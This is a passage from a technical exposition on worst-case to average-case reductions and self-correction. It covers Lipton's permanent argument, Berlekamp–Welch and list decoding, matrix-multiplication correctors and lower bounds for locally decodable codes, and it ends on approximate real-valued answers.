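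For a 20 × 20 matrix of 0s and 1s, the permanent is at most 20!, and the product of the twelve primes from 23 to 71 exceeds that. One run for each prime takes 12 · 21 = 252 queries. Corson (2003), in *Lecture 16*, adds up the failure probabilities of all the queries, which would give 252ε here. If the corrector takes a separate vote for each prime before combining the remainders, an error rate of 1/63 is low enough, but it has to hold for each prime. If the solver always fails for one prime, that remainder is wrong and so is the combined number.

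The method also needs exact answers. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues note in *Testing Permanent Oracles* that with real or complex numbers, interpolation magnifies small errors exponentially as the degree grows.

### If most matrices are easy, all of them are

If a fast program computes permanents modulo p correctly for all but a 1/(3(n + 1)) fraction of matrices, the corrector turns it into a fast randomised procedure that works for every matrix. Valiant's theorem then gives fast randomised procedures for every problem in #P. So if no fast randomised procedure computes every permanent, every fast program errs on more than 1/(3(n + 1)) of the matrices for infinitely many sizes n.

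Not every hard problem is like this. Zhao points out that some natural kinds of random logical formula are mostly easy to classify as satisfiable or not, although nobody expects a fast method for all formulas. Christiano's intuition for the difference, in *Lecture 16* (2009), is that combinatorial problems often have a small set of very hard instances, while almost all instances of algebraic problems tend to be equally hard.

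Lipton's bound alone doesn't show that the permanent is hard to compute for almost all matrices. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices the threshold error rate is 1/3,003, so the argument doesn't rule out a fast program that is right on 99.9% of them. Later proofs close most of this gap. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) states that computing even a small fraction of permanents correctly is #P-hard if the prime is large enough.

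Researchers have since used Lipton's argument as a model for other problems. *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling* (2018) builds on it to show that computing output probabilities is as hard for random quantum circuits as it is in the worst case. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) describes polynomials that are hard to evaluate on most inputs, assuming standard conjectures about problems such as finding shortest paths between all points of a network.

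### Random matrices and the ones people use

"Most matrices" here means most matrices with independent, uniformly random entries modulo p. The matrices whose permanents people want, such as 0/1 tables of workers and jobs, are very different. In a random 20 × 20 matrix modulo 23, the chance that every entry is 0 or 1 is about 10⁻⁴²⁴. A solver could therefore be wrong on every 0/1 matrix of that size and still be right often enough for the corrector to recover all their permanents.

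This method can't correct a solver that is right on 99.9% of 0/1 matrices but useless on all others, because the corrector's queries almost never contain only 0s and 1s. Corson states Lipton's theorem for random 0/1 matrices, but the proof calls the solver on uniformly random matrices modulo p, so it doesn't show that permanents of random 0/1 matrices are hard.

For some other problems, *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness* (2020) does convert random field elements to random bits. It uses many small primes, each about as large as the logarithm of the input size, and needs a second reduction to turn random inputs over each field into random bits.

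## How many wrong answers can a corrector tolerate?

Lipton's corrector for the permanent fails whenever exactly one of its n + 1 answers is wrong, so the error rate it can tolerate shrinks roughly as 1/(n + 1). Suppose the polynomial has degree 10 and the solver errs on 10% of inputs. The corrector makes 11 queries and gets 1.1 wrong answers on average, so the bound on its failure probability is 110%, which guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent across queries, all 11 answers would be right only 31% of the time.

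The remedy is to ask for more values than interpolation needs and to use the surplus to find the wrong ones.

### Finding the wrong answers

Suppose the corrector queries N values of a polynomial g of degree at most d, and at most e of the answers are wrong. Then g matches at least N − e answers. If another polynomial of degree at most d also matched at least N − e answers, it would agree with g on at least N − 2e points. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, so g is the only one that matches that many answers when N − 2e > d, which means e is at most (N − d − 1)/2.

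The corrector still has to find g. With 31 answers, 10 of them wrong, there are about 44 million ways to choose which 10 to throw out. Elwyn Berlekamp and Lloyd Welch patented a much faster method in 1986. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* (Trevisan, 2004) presents the method with a proof.

Call the points t₁, …, t_N and the answers y₁, …, y_N. Let E(t) be a polynomial of degree e that is zero at every point where the answer is wrong. Then y_i · E(t_i) = g(t_i) · E(t_i) at every point, because either the answer is right or both sides are zero. The product g · E is a polynomial of degree at most d + e; call it Q. The algorithm doesn't know E or Q, but it knows that they satisfy

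Q(t_i) = y_i · E(t_i), for i from 1 to N

These equations are linear in the unknown coefficients of Q and E. If we set the leading coefficient of E to 1, there are d + 2e + 1 unknowns, which is no more than the number of equations. Gaussian elimination solves them in about N³ steps, and Q divided by E is g.

If fewer than e answers are wrong, the equations have several solutions, but all give the same quotient. For two solutions (Q, E) and (Q′, E′), the products Q · E′ and Q′ · E both equal y_i · E(t_i) · E′(t_i) at all N points. Both products have degree at most d + 2e, which is less than N, so they are the same polynomial.

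We can try this on the permanent computed earlier modulo 11, where the solver gave 7 instead of 6 to the second query and nothing in the three answers showed it. Two more queries, at t = 4 and t = 5, bring the answers to 2, 7, 0, 6 and 2. With N = 5 and d = 2, the algorithm can correct one error, so E(t) = t + a and Q has degree at most 3. The values of such a polynomial at five consecutive points always satisfy

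Q(1) − 4Q(2) + 6Q(3) − 4Q(4) + Q(5) = 0

Substituting y_i · (t_i + a) for each value gives −140 − 48a = 0, which is 3 + 7a = 0 modulo 11. So a = 9, which equals −2 modulo 11, and E(t) = t − 2, so the wrong answer is at t = 2. The other four answers lie on a polynomial of degree 2 whose value at 0 is 10, the correct permanent.

For a polynomial of degree 10, 31 queries are enough to correct up to 10 wrong answers. At an error rate of 10%, we expect 3.1. The queries all lie on one line through x, so any one of them determines the rest, and a solver's wrong answers could be bunched on a few lines. We therefore can't assume the errors are independent, and we use only their average. By Markov's inequality, a count that averages 3.1 is 11 or more with probability at most 3.1/11, or about 28%. Since this is below one half, a majority vote over repeated runs works. By Hoeffding's inequality, 49 runs,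 or 1,519 queries, reduce the final error probability to at most 1%.

### From lines to curves

Trevisan credits this corrector to Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*. His account uses 3d queries and an error rate below 1/12, so the expected number of wrong answers is below d/4. The decoder can handle any number below d, so by Markov's inequality it fails with probability at most 1/4. The acceptable error rate doesn't depend on the degree d, so it is the same for a 10 × 10 permanent as for a 1,000 × 1,000 one, though the larger one needs more queries.

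The figure 1/12 is used for convenience, and the vote works for any ε below 1/4 if N is large enough. As N grows, the decoder can correct errors in nearly half of the answers, so by Markov's inequality it fails with probability at most a little over 2ε.

Correcting along lines can fail once the solver's error rate exceeds 1/4. For example, a solver could return f + 1 instead of f on just over half the points of just over half the lines through a target x. Its error rate would be barely above 1/4, but on most lines through x a decoder that reads the whole line would output f + 1, so the majority vote would give f(x) + 1.

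Gemmell and Sudan (1992), in *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials*, got past this by replacing the line with a random quadratic curve. The corrector draws two random points r and s and queries

x + tr + t²s

for many nonzero values of t. The curve still passes through x at t = 0. For any two different nonzero values of t, each possible pair of queries comes from exactly one choice of r and s, so the two queries are independent of each other. (Any three, together with x, are not.) Errors can no longer bunch together in the way that defeated lines. With pairwise independence the variances of the individual errors add up, and Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance that the number of errors strays far from its average.

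A polynomial of degree d has degree up to 2d along the curve, so the decoder corrects only (N − 2d − 1)/2 errors. The curve is usually still the better choice. With d = 10, ε = 10% and 101 queries, the decoder can correct 40 errors. The expected number of errors is 10.1, with a variance of 9.09, so the chance of 41 or more is at most 9.09/30.9², which is below 1%. One run along the curve takes 101 calls to do what took 1,519 with lines.

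The method works for any fixed error rate below 1/2 if the field is large enough. For 1,000 × 1,000 permanents, Lipton's theorem required an error rate of at most 1/3,003. With 21,000 queries on a curve and arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 21,000, the method tolerates a solver that errs on 40% of matrices, and a run fails with probability below 0.5%. Over large fields, it therefore covers fast programs that are right on 99.9% of such matrices, a case Lipton's theorem left open.

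### Two functions that fit equally well

At an error rate of 1/2, choosing better queries no longer helps. Let f be a polynomial of degree at most d, and let a solver return f(x) on half the inputs and f(x) + 1 on the other half. Since f + 1 is also a polynomial of degree at most d, each polynomial disagrees with the solver on half the inputs. A procedure that knows only the solver's answers and the degree bound can't tell which polynomial the user meant, even if it reads every answer.

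This is the unique-decoding limit. It is slightly below 1/2 because two different polynomials can agree on up to d/p of the inputs, and a solver can match both of them there. The limit is (1 − d/p)/2, or about 45% for degree 10 modulo 103.

For linear functions over bits the limit is only 1/4, since two different parity functions agree on half of all strings. The AND of two bits, which came up in the linearity test, is exactly at the limit. The zero function, the first bit and the second bit each differ from it on one string in four. When the two-call corrector runs on AND for the string 10, each trial returns the second bit of the random string r, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The vote should be tied, and it is, because these three linear functions do not all have the same value at 10.

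So for parity functions the simple corrector works up to the highest error rate that any corrector can tolerate, although it needs many more trials near that limit. With ε = 1/8, 19 trials were enough for a final error of 1%. At ε = 24%, each trial is guaranteed only a 52% chance of success, and by Hoeffding's inequality 5,757 trials are enough for the same final error. For linear functions modulo a large prime, the limit is close to 1/2, but the two-call corrector only tolerates error rates well below it.

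### Short lists of candidates

A solver that makes more errors than this can still be informative. More than one function may fit its answers, but often only a few do, and a procedure can find them all. Peter Elias studied this idea, called list decoding, in 1957.

Over bits, the coordinates from the proof of the linearity test limit the length of the list. A parity function that agrees with the solver P on a fraction 1/2 + γ of the strings has coordinate 2γ. The squares of all the coordinates add up to 1, so at most 1/(4γ²) parity functions can agree with P that often. For 60% agreement, the list has at most 25 entries, however long the strings are.

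Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a fast way to produce the list in 1989. Let L be a parity function that agrees with P on 60% of strings. The usual corrector calls P twice per trial, and two calls that are each right 60% of the time may both be right as rarely as 20% of the time. If we knew L(r), we could compute L(z) from the single call P(z + r) and be right 60% of the time. Goldreich and Levin's algorithm guesses such values instead of asking for them:

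1. It draws ten random strings and tries all 1,024 possible guesses for the ten bits that L assigns to them.
2. For each of the 1,023 nonempty subsets of the ten strings, it adds up the strings and adds up the guessed bits. Since L is linear, ten right guesses make all 1,023 sums right.
3. To estimate L(z), it calls P on z plus each of these sums, adds the corresponding guessed bits and takes the majority.
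4. It treats this majority rule as a new solver and applies the two-call corrector to it.

The 1,023 sums are pairwise independent, which is all Chebyshev's inequality requires. With the right guesses, the majority is wrong for at most 2.4% of strings on average. By Markov's inequality, the new solver's error rate is therefore below 1/8 with probability over 80%, and in that case one of the 1,024 rounds yields L. If the algorithm had drawn 1,023 independent strings, it would have had to try 2¹⁰²³ guesses.

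Choosing from the list takes information that P's answers don't contain, but this information is available in the cryptographic problem that Goldreich and Levin had in mind. Suppose F is a function easy to compute and hard to invert, and an attacker sees F(a) for a secret string a. Suppose the attacker also has a program that predicts the parity of a random subset of a's bits 60% of the time. The algorithm turns this program into a short list of candidates for a, and the attacker finds the right one by applying F to each. So if nobody can invert F, nobody can predict those parities much better than by tossing a coin.

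For polynomials, Madhu Sudan found a list decoder in 1997 that we can read as an extension of Berlekamp and Welch's algorithm. Their algorithm in effect looks for an expression y · E(t) − Q(t) that is zero at every pair (t_i, y_i). Sudan's allows higher powers of y. For the solver that mixes f and f + 1, the expression

(y − f(t)) · (y − f(t) − 1)

is zero at every pair, and factoring it reveals both candidates. In general the algorithm finds some nonzero polynomial B(t, y) that is zero at all N pairs. If g fits many of the answers, then B(t, g(t)) is zero at many values of t. Once there are more of these than its degree, it must be zero everywhere, and then y − g(t) is a factor of B.

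Counting coefficients shows that a suitable B exists whenever g fits more than √(2(d + 1)N) answers. For d = 10 and N = 1,000, this requires 149 right answers, compared with 506 for unique decoding. The list has at most 13 entries. A refinement by Venkatesan Guruswami and Sudan lowers the requirement to 105.

Polynomials in many variables have list decoders too. *Learning Polynomials with Queries* (Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan) gives an algorithm that lists every polynomial of degree d that agrees with the solver on a small fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is at least of the order of √(d/p). Its running time is exponential in d. *Pseudorandom Generators without the XOR Lemma* (Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan) gives a faster method. Trevisan describes its output as a list of short procedures rather than polynomials. Each procedure is a corrector for one candidate polynomial, which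 it can compute at any input by calling the solver.

### A permanent solver that is nearly always wrong

A user who wants permanents knows more about f than its degree. As Arora and colleagues explain in their survey of earlier testers, the permanent of an n × n matrix reduces to permanents of smaller ones:

perm(A) = a₁ · perm(A₁) + … + aₙ · perm(Aₙ)

Here a₁, …, aₙ are the entries of the first row, and A_j is what remains of A without its first row and jth column. This rule is enough to choose from a list. Applied directly it would be useless, because n matrices become n(n − 1) and finally n! products. In 1999 Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar combined it with list decoding so that each step leaves only one smaller matrix to deal with:

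1. The corrector constructs a random curve D(t) of matrices of size n − 1 that passes through all the smaller matrices, with D(1) = A₁ and so on up to D(n) = Aₙ. At other values of t, D(t) is uniformly random, and any two such matrices are independent. Along the curve, the permanent is a polynomial in t of degree below n².
2. It asks the solver for the permanent of D(t) at many values of t and list-decodes the answers.
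3. It picks a value of t at which all the candidates on the list differ, computes the permanent of that one matrix by the same procedure, and keeps the candidate that matches.
4. It evaluates this candidate at t = 1, …, n, which gives perm(A₁), …, perm(Aₙ), and applies the rule.

A value of t for step 3 exists if the field is large, because any two candidates agree at fewer than n² points. The matrix size then falls from n to n − 1 and so on down to 1, where the permanent is the single entry.

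Suppose the solver is right on 1% of matrices of every size up to 99, and the user wants the permanent of a 100 × 100 matrix. By Sudan's bound, the first step needs a little over 200 million queries and produces at most about 200 candidates. This is hardly practical, since decoding 200 million answers takes far longer than collecting them, but the work grows only as a power of n. That remains true if the solver's success rate falls as n grows, say as 1/n³, provided the prime is large enough. The prime must also be much larger than the inverse of the success rate, because a program that always answers 0 is right on about 1/p of all matrices.

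So if permanents are hard in the worst case, a fast program can't get even a small fraction of them right over such fields. The corrector gets around the unique-decoding limit here by using more than the polynomial's degree. It needs a solver for every smaller size and a rule that connects the sizes, and most low-degree polynomials have no such rule.

### Matrix products at 1%

Wrong answers are easier to reject in matrix multiplication. To check whether C = AB, the user picks a random vector v and compares Cv with A(Bv). This takes about n² steps, and modulo a prime p a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, so a few repetitions expose it. A corrector for products therefore needs only some of its trials to succeed, rather than most.

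With the four-product identity, even that can fail when the solver is rarely right. Suppose the solver works modulo 101 and is right only when the top-left entry of the first matrix is 1, which is true of about 1% of inputs. To multiply A by B, the corrector sends the solver products whose first matrix is either R or A − R. Both of these can have a 1 in the top-left corner only if A has a 2 there, so every trial fails for any other A.

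Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues (2022) proved in *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* that a corrector can work with a solver that is right on only a small fraction α of inputs, where the earlier reduction needed 3/4. Additive combinatorics studies sums of members of a set. One of its theorems, the Bogolyubov–Ruzsa lemma, shows that if a set makes up a fixed fraction of a space, the sums and differences of four of its members fill a large subspace, even if the set has no structure. Asadi and colleagues proved a probabilistic version, in which each element of the subspace can be written as such a combination in many ways, so random sampling finds one.

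In the example, the solver's good first matrices are those with a 1 in the corner. If A has a 0 in the corner, the corrector can write it as R₁ + R₂ − R₃ − R₄ with all four matrices good, because 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. A random choice of the four works about once in a million attempts. For any other A, the corrector sets the corner entry to 0 and afterwards adds that entry's contribution to the product, which is a multiple of one row of B. The general method also gets most of the product from solver calls inside the subspace, and the corrector computes a small leftover part itself.

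The slowdown depends on α but not on the size of the matrices. If the field has at least 2/α elements, the corrector takes on the order of 1/α⁴ times as long as the solver, a factor of 100 million for α = 1%. In smaller fields the factor is exp(O(log⁵(1/α))). Since neither factor grows with n, a solver that takes n^2.1 steps and is right on 1% of pairs would yield a randomised algorithm that multiplies every pair in time proportional to n^2.1.

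*Matrix Multiplication Reductions* (Gola, Shinkar and Singh, 2024) reports that Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu cut the factor to the order of 1/α in 2023. They divided the output matrix into blocks, so that one large product contains many small ones, and applied a direct-product theorem, a general result about solving many instances at once.

All of these results assume that when the solver succeeds, every entry of the product is right. Gola and colleagues consider a solver that may never return a fully correct matrix. If it gets more than 7/8 of the entries right on average, the four-product identity still works, provided that before each trial the corrector rotates the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second by random amounts, then undoes the rotation in the answer. A solver that always errs in the same positions then spoils different entries in different trials, and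 an entry-by-entry vote over a number of trials proportional to log n recovers the whole product.

Over bits, a program that returns only zeros gets about half of the entries right, so the question is whether a solver that gets 51% right can be corrected. Gola and colleagues can correct such a solver if it never returns a 1 where the true entry is 0. Every 1 it returns is then correct, and the Bogolyubov–Ruzsa lemma applies to the inputs that produce the 1s. They leave open whether correction is possible at 51% when the solver errs in both directions.

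## How much redundancy must the answers contain?

The correctors for linear functions and polynomials all work because a function's values at different inputs constrain one another. A linear function modulo 101 has a value at each of 101 inputs, but its value at 1 determines all the others. We can measure this redundancy using coding theory. If we list f's answers to all inputs in a fixed order, the list is a codeword, one of the strings that an error-correcting code allows. The solver's list is a copy with a fraction ε of its entries wrong, and a self-corrector reads a few entries of the copy to recover one entry of the original. Trevisan notes that computer scientists came to see the early self-correctors this way only in the late 1990s.

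### Admissible functions must be far apart

A function is admissible if the user can't rule it out in advance. For the parity corrector, every parity function is admissible. Suppose the corrector should tolerate e wrong answers among N inputs, so ε = e/N, and two admissible functions f and g differ on at most 2e inputs.

The argument behind the unique-decoding limit for polynomials then works for this pair too. Suppose a solver P copies f on half of the inputs where f and g differ, and g on all other inputs. P makes at most e errors whichever function is correct. At an input x where f(x) and g(x) differ, the corrector gets the same answers from P whether the user wants f or g, so it can't return f(x) and g(x) with probability 2/3 each.

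If two admissible functions differ on fewer than a 2ε fraction of inputs, no corrector can work for both at error rate ε. Conversely, if every two admissible functions differ on at least 2e + 1 inputs, only one of them can differ from P on at most e inputs, and a corrector with unlimited time can find it by trying them all. Outside knowledge helps by shrinking the set of admissible functions, as a known value does for linear functions and the rule that links permanents of different sizes does for permanents.

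### A table of unrelated facts

Suppose a solver stores the results of 1,000 coin tosses and answers questions about them. Any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables could be the true one, so a corrector can't fix even one wrong answer. If the solver is wrong only about toss 312, it is 99.9% accurate, but its other 999 answers are exactly what they would be if it were right about that toss, so asking about the other tosses can't reveal the error. Likewise, a corrector can't fix an AI's wrong answer if none of the AI's other answers bear on it.

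The redundancy has to come from further questions about the same facts. An error-correcting code supplies these questions by encoding a message of k symbols as a longer codeword of n symbols. The code's rate is k/n.

A corrector that reads only a few positions needs more than large distances between codewords. A Reed–Solomon code can use 1,000 symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 999 and list the polynomial's values at 2,000 points modulo 2,003. Any two codewords differ in at least 1,001 positions, so the code can correct 500 errors. But any 999 values are consistent with every possible value at another point, so recovering one position from the others takes at least 1,000 queries. Music CDs avoid reading so many positions by splitting the data into small blocks and encoding each one separately, but damage to a single block can then destroy its contents even if the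 rest of the disc is perfect.

### Recovering one symbol from a few

A code is *locally decodable* with q queries at error rate ε if some randomised procedure can recover any message symbol by reading at most q positions of the corrupted codeword. The procedure must succeed with at least a fixed probability, say 2/3, for every message and every way of corrupting up to a fraction ε of the codeword. A code is *locally correctable* if the same holds for every symbol of the codeword. A self-corrector that works on every input is a local corrector for the function's table. Local decoding is enough for a user who cares about only k of the n possible questions.

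The Hadamard code is the simplest example. For a message of three bits, x₁x₂x₃, it has 8 positions, one for each set of message bits, and each position holds the parity of its set. Position 110, for instance, holds x₁ + x₂ modulo 2. The message 101 has this codeword:

| Position | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

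To recover x₁, the decoder picks a random position a, reads the bits at a and a + 100, and adds them. The possible pairs of positions are 000 with 100, 001 with 101, 010 with 110, and 011 with 111. The bits in each pair add up to 1, which is x₁. If someone flips the bit at 110, the pair 010 and 110 gives 0 and the other three still give 1, so a trial succeeds with probability 3/4. A second error in a different pair produces a tie. No decoder can correct every pattern of two errors here, because any two codewords differ in exactly 4 positions.

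The code is also locally correctable, since reading positions a and a + b recovers position b. This is the same corrector as for parity functions, because each codeword is the table of a parity function and the message lists that function's coefficients.

For the 1,000 coin tosses, the code adds questions such as "Was the number of heads among tosses 3, 17 and 256 odd?" If a solver answers more than three quarters of these correctly, the user can recover every toss. But the solver has to work out its answers from the true results. If it uses a table with one false entry, its answers form a perfect codeword for the wrong message. Half of all sets of tosses include the false entry, so half of the answers are wrong, and the corrector's guarantee doesn't apply.

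### Polynomials as codes

The tables of low-degree polynomials form the Reed–Muller codes, and Lipton's procedure of querying along a random line is a local corrector for them. Trevisan describes a version in which the message appears inside the codeword. With polynomials of degree 2, it stores one message symbol x_ij for each pair of variables and encodes the message as

p(z) = Σ x_ij · z_i · z_j, over all pairs i < j

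Setting z_i and z_j to 1 and all other variables to 0 makes p equal to x_ij. Since p has degree 2, three queries on a line recover any value if the field is large enough, and the integers modulo 5 are. With 46 variables there are 1,035 pairs, and the codeword has 5⁴⁶ positions, or about 10³².

A corrector that makes more queries can work with a much shorter codeword. A polynomial of degree 50 in two variables has 1,326 coefficients, and its full table of values modulo 101 has only 10,201 entries. To recover one entry, the corrector can read all 100 other points on a random line through it and apply Berlekamp and Welch's algorithm. At an error rate of 5%, this succeeds with probability at least 80%.

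| Code | Message symbols | Codeword positions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 2 |
| Polynomials of degree 2 in 46 variables | 1,035 | about 10³² | 3 |
| Polynomials of degree 50 in 2 variables | 1,326 | 10,201 | 100 |
| Reed–Solomon | 1,000 | 2,000 | at least 1,000 |

### Why the queries have to be spread out

Most of these decoders make uniformly random queries, and concentrating on a few well-chosen positions would give essentially no advantage. Katz and Trevisan proved this in 2000 in *On the Efficiency of Local Decoding Procedures for Error-Correcting Codes*. If a decoder makes q queries and tolerates any errors in a fraction ε of the codeword's n positions, it can be replaced by one that reads no position with probability above q/(εn). The replacement has the same guaranteed chance of success on uncorrupted codewords. Evenly spread queries would read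 each position with probability q/n, so at ε = 1% the replacement reads no position with more than 100 times that probability.

In the proof, a position is favoured for a given message symbol if the decoder reads it with probability above q/(εn) when recovering that symbol. The reading probabilities add up to at most q, so fewer than εn positions are favoured. An adversary could overwrite all of them with zeros without exceeding the permitted number of errors, so the decoder must still succeed. The new decoder therefore runs the old one and, whenever the old one requests a favoured position, supplies a zero instead of reading it.

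Gopi's *Lecture 13* (2019) also proves a converse. If each of q queries lands on any given one of the n positions with probability at most c/n, then errors in a fraction ε of the positions lower the chance of success by at most qcε. For uniform queries c is 1, which gives the familiar bound of qε. Protection against errors in arbitrary places thus almost requires the uniform queries of a random self-reduction.

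This result rules out one-query codes for long messages. At ε = 1%, each message bit would need at least 1% of the positions to carry information about it. Some position would then carry information about at least 1% of the message bits, which is more than one symbol can hold once the message is long. By Katz and Trevisan's formula, a code with one bit per position and a 75% chance of success can store at most 529 bits at this error rate, however long the codeword is.

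The same idea gives a lower bound on length for codes with more queries. Because the decoder spreads its reads, each message bit has many separate groups of q positions that reveal something about it, just as each message bit has four pairs in the three-bit Hadamard code. Gopi shows that the number of such groups is proportional to n. A random sample of roughly n^(1−1/q) positions then contains a whole group for any given message bit with probability at least 1/4. The sample therefore carries information about a constant fraction of the message, so its size must be at least proportional to k. This makes n at least proportional to k^(q/(q−1)), which is k² for two queries and k^1.5 for three. No code with a fixed number of queries can therefore keep its length proportional to the length of the message.

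### The price of two queries

A code that can be decoded with two queries must be far longer than k². For linear codes over bits, we can see why by placing the code's positions on a k-dimensional cube. Each position holds the parity of some set of message bits, so we put it at the corner for that set. If two positions add up to the message bit x_i, their sets differ only in i, so an edge of the cube joins their corners.

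Suppose each message bit has αn separate pairs that reveal it. If the n corners are all different, these pairs form αkn edges among them. But at most (n/2) · log₂ n edges can join n corners of a cube, so log₂ n is at least 2αk, and n is at least 2^(2αk). Goldreich, Karloff, Schulman and Trevisan proved this bound in 2002, and it holds even if several positions share a corner. In the three-bit Hadamard code, the 8 positions fill the whole cube and α is 1/2, so the bound equals the code's length, 8.

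In *Exponential Lower Bound for 2-Query Locally Decodable Codes via a Quantum Argument*, Kerenidis and de Wolf extended the exponential bound to nonlinear codes. They turn a codeword into a state of about log₂ n quantum bits from which one can guess any single message bit better than by chance. Such a state needs a number of quantum bits proportional to k, so n must be exponential in k. The theorem is about classical codes, and in 2004 Trevisan listed finding a proof without quantum information theory as an open problem.

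### Three queries, and a large gap

For three queries, nobody knows even roughly how long the code must be. For a long time the shortest known codes had lengths like 2^√k, as codes built from polynomials of degree 2 do. Sergey Yekhanin and Klim Efremenko then found much shorter ones, now called matching vector codes. Their length still grows faster than any fixed power of k, but it is 2 raised to an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of k, even k^0.01.

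The best lower bound is only polynomial. *A Near-Cubic Lower Bound for 3-Query Locally Decodable Codes* (Alrabiah, Guruswami and colleagues, 2023) proved that n must be at least k³, up to logarithmic factors. The previous record was about k², and the exponent 3 is still the best known in 2026. The proof turns each group of three positions that reveals a message bit into an equation requiring the three symbols to add up to that bit. If the code works, then for every message, the codeword nearly satisfies the whole system. The proof then picks the message bits at random and shows that if n is too small, there are so many equations for so few unknowns that no string comes close to satisfying them. *Improved Lower Bounds for all Odd-Query Locally Decodable Codes* (2024) extends the bound to k^(q/(q−2)) for every odd number of queries q ≥ 3, again ignoring logarithmic factors, which gives only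 k^(5/3) for five queries.

A code needs more redundancy to let a user correct every position than to let them recover only the message. Kothari and Manohar (2023) showed in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linear 3-Query Locally Correctable Codes* that if a linear code over bits encodes k message symbols and lets a user correct any position with three reads, its length must be at least 2^(c·k^(1/8)) for some constant c > 0. Matching vector codes are linear and shorter than this, so three reads are enough to recover any message symbol but not every position in the codeword.

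A year later, *Near-Tight Bounds for 3-Query Locally Correctable Binary Linear Codes via Rainbow Cycles* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2024) raised the exponent to about √k. Reed–Muller codes match that up to a slowly growing factor, so they are nearly the best possible linear codes for three-query correction over bits. Much less is known about nonlinear codes, for which *Exponential Lower Bounds for Smooth 3-LCCs and Sharp Bounds for Designs* (Kothari and Manohar, 2024) improves on k³ only by a polynomial factor.

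### Permission to decline

A *relaxed* decoder may decline to answer when it detects corruption. It must always return the right symbol if the codeword is uncorrupted, and otherwise must, with high probability, either return the right symbol or decline. Declining is similar to a program checker reporting that a solver is faulty. Stronger definitions limit how often the decoder may decline. *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (Gur, Minzer and colleagues, 2025) uses one that requires the decoder to recover roughly 84% of the message symbols when 1% of the codeword is corrupt.

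Codes can be much shorter if the decoder is allowed to decline to answer. Eli Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and others introduced relaxed codes that use a fixed number of queries q and have length k^(1+O(1/q)), where the exponent approaches 1 as q grows. They start from an ordinary code and attach to each message bit a proof that the bit agrees with the rest of the codeword. The decoder checks the proof by reading a few positions and declines if the check fails. *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026) proves that no relaxed code can be much shorter than this with the same number of queries. According to *Amortized Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026), the best relaxed codes of constant rate need only a little over (log n)² queries.

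With two queries, though, letting the decoder decline to answer hardly helps. Block, Blocki and colleagues proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for 2-query Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2023; full version 2026) that binary two-query relaxed codes still need exponential length. Suppose the decoder reads codeword bits u and v to find x_i, and u can be either 0 or 1 whichever value x_i has. Then there are valid codewords for all four combinations of u and x_i. The decoder must answer correctly on each of them, so each combination must give a different pair of values for u and v. Two bits have only four possible pairs of values, so none is left on which the decoder could decline.

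The decoder can therefore decline only on pairs of bits that are fixed once x_i takes a certain value. Block and colleagues show that, after fixing some of the message bits, such positions are rare for a constant fraction of the remaining message bits. An adversary could corrupt all of these positions, so the decoder must work without them, which leaves an ordinary two-query code.

With three queries, letting the decoder decline to answer does allow shorter codes, at least when each position can hold one of several symbols instead of a single bit. Gur and colleagues constructed relaxed codes of length about k², below the near-cubic minimum for ordinary locally decodable codes. They also note that binary linear codes gain nothing from relaxation at three queries. The gain depends on accepting some risk of a wrong answer. *When Relaxation Does Not Help* (2026) shows that if a relaxed decoder's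 chance of returning a wrong symbol is small enough, the code also works as an ordinary locally decodable code, so it has to be as long as one.

### Longer questions or more of them

A solver that computes a codeword's entries on demand doesn't need to store the codeword. For example, it doesn't need to list the permanents of all 20 × 20 matrices modulo 23. The codeword's length n still matters because each question must specify a position, which takes log₂ n bits.

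A yes/no problem with 30-bit inputs has a table of k = 2³⁰ entries, about a billion. If we encoded the table with the Hadamard code, each question would pick out a set of entries and so would be a billion bits long. With a code of length k³, a question takes only 90 bits, but the decoder needs more queries. Trevisan describes how complexity theorists use codes with polynomial length and a number of queries that is a power of log k. They treat the encoded table as a new problem, and a solver that is right on most inputs of the new problem then yields correct answers on every input of the old one.

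The solver has to handle the new problem, and a single encoded entry may depend on all billion answers to the old one. This is no obstacle for the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, because a program with that much time can compute the whole table and encode it. For an easier problem, answering one encoded question can take far more work than answering the user's original question.

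## What happens when the answers are only approximately right?

For every corrector so far, an answer has been either exactly right or wrong. Programs that work with real numbers seldom give exact answers. A program that computes x/3 to two decimal places is wrong at every whole number that isn't a multiple of 3, so its error rate on whole numbers is about 67%, although no answer is off by more than 1/300.

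A better description of such a solver uses two numbers, a tolerance η and the fraction ε of inputs on which the solver misses by more than η:

Pr over x [ |P(x) − f(x)| > η ] ≤ ε

With η = 1/300, the program for x/3 has ε = 0. Many real programs round every answer and also have a few serious bugs. A corrector should repair the bugs without making the rounding much worse.

### A range has edges

The random queries can also fall outside the input range. Modulo 101, sums wrap around, so x + r is exactly as random as r, but sums of real numbers don't wrap around. If r is uniform from 0 to 100 and x = 60, then x + r is uniform from 60 to 160, and 60% of the queries are above 100.

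Drawing r from a smaller range fails when x is near the edge. If x = 99, r can be at most 1, so x + r always lies between 99 and 100. A solver that is wrong only in that interval has an error rate of 1%, but every trial uses one of its wrong answers.

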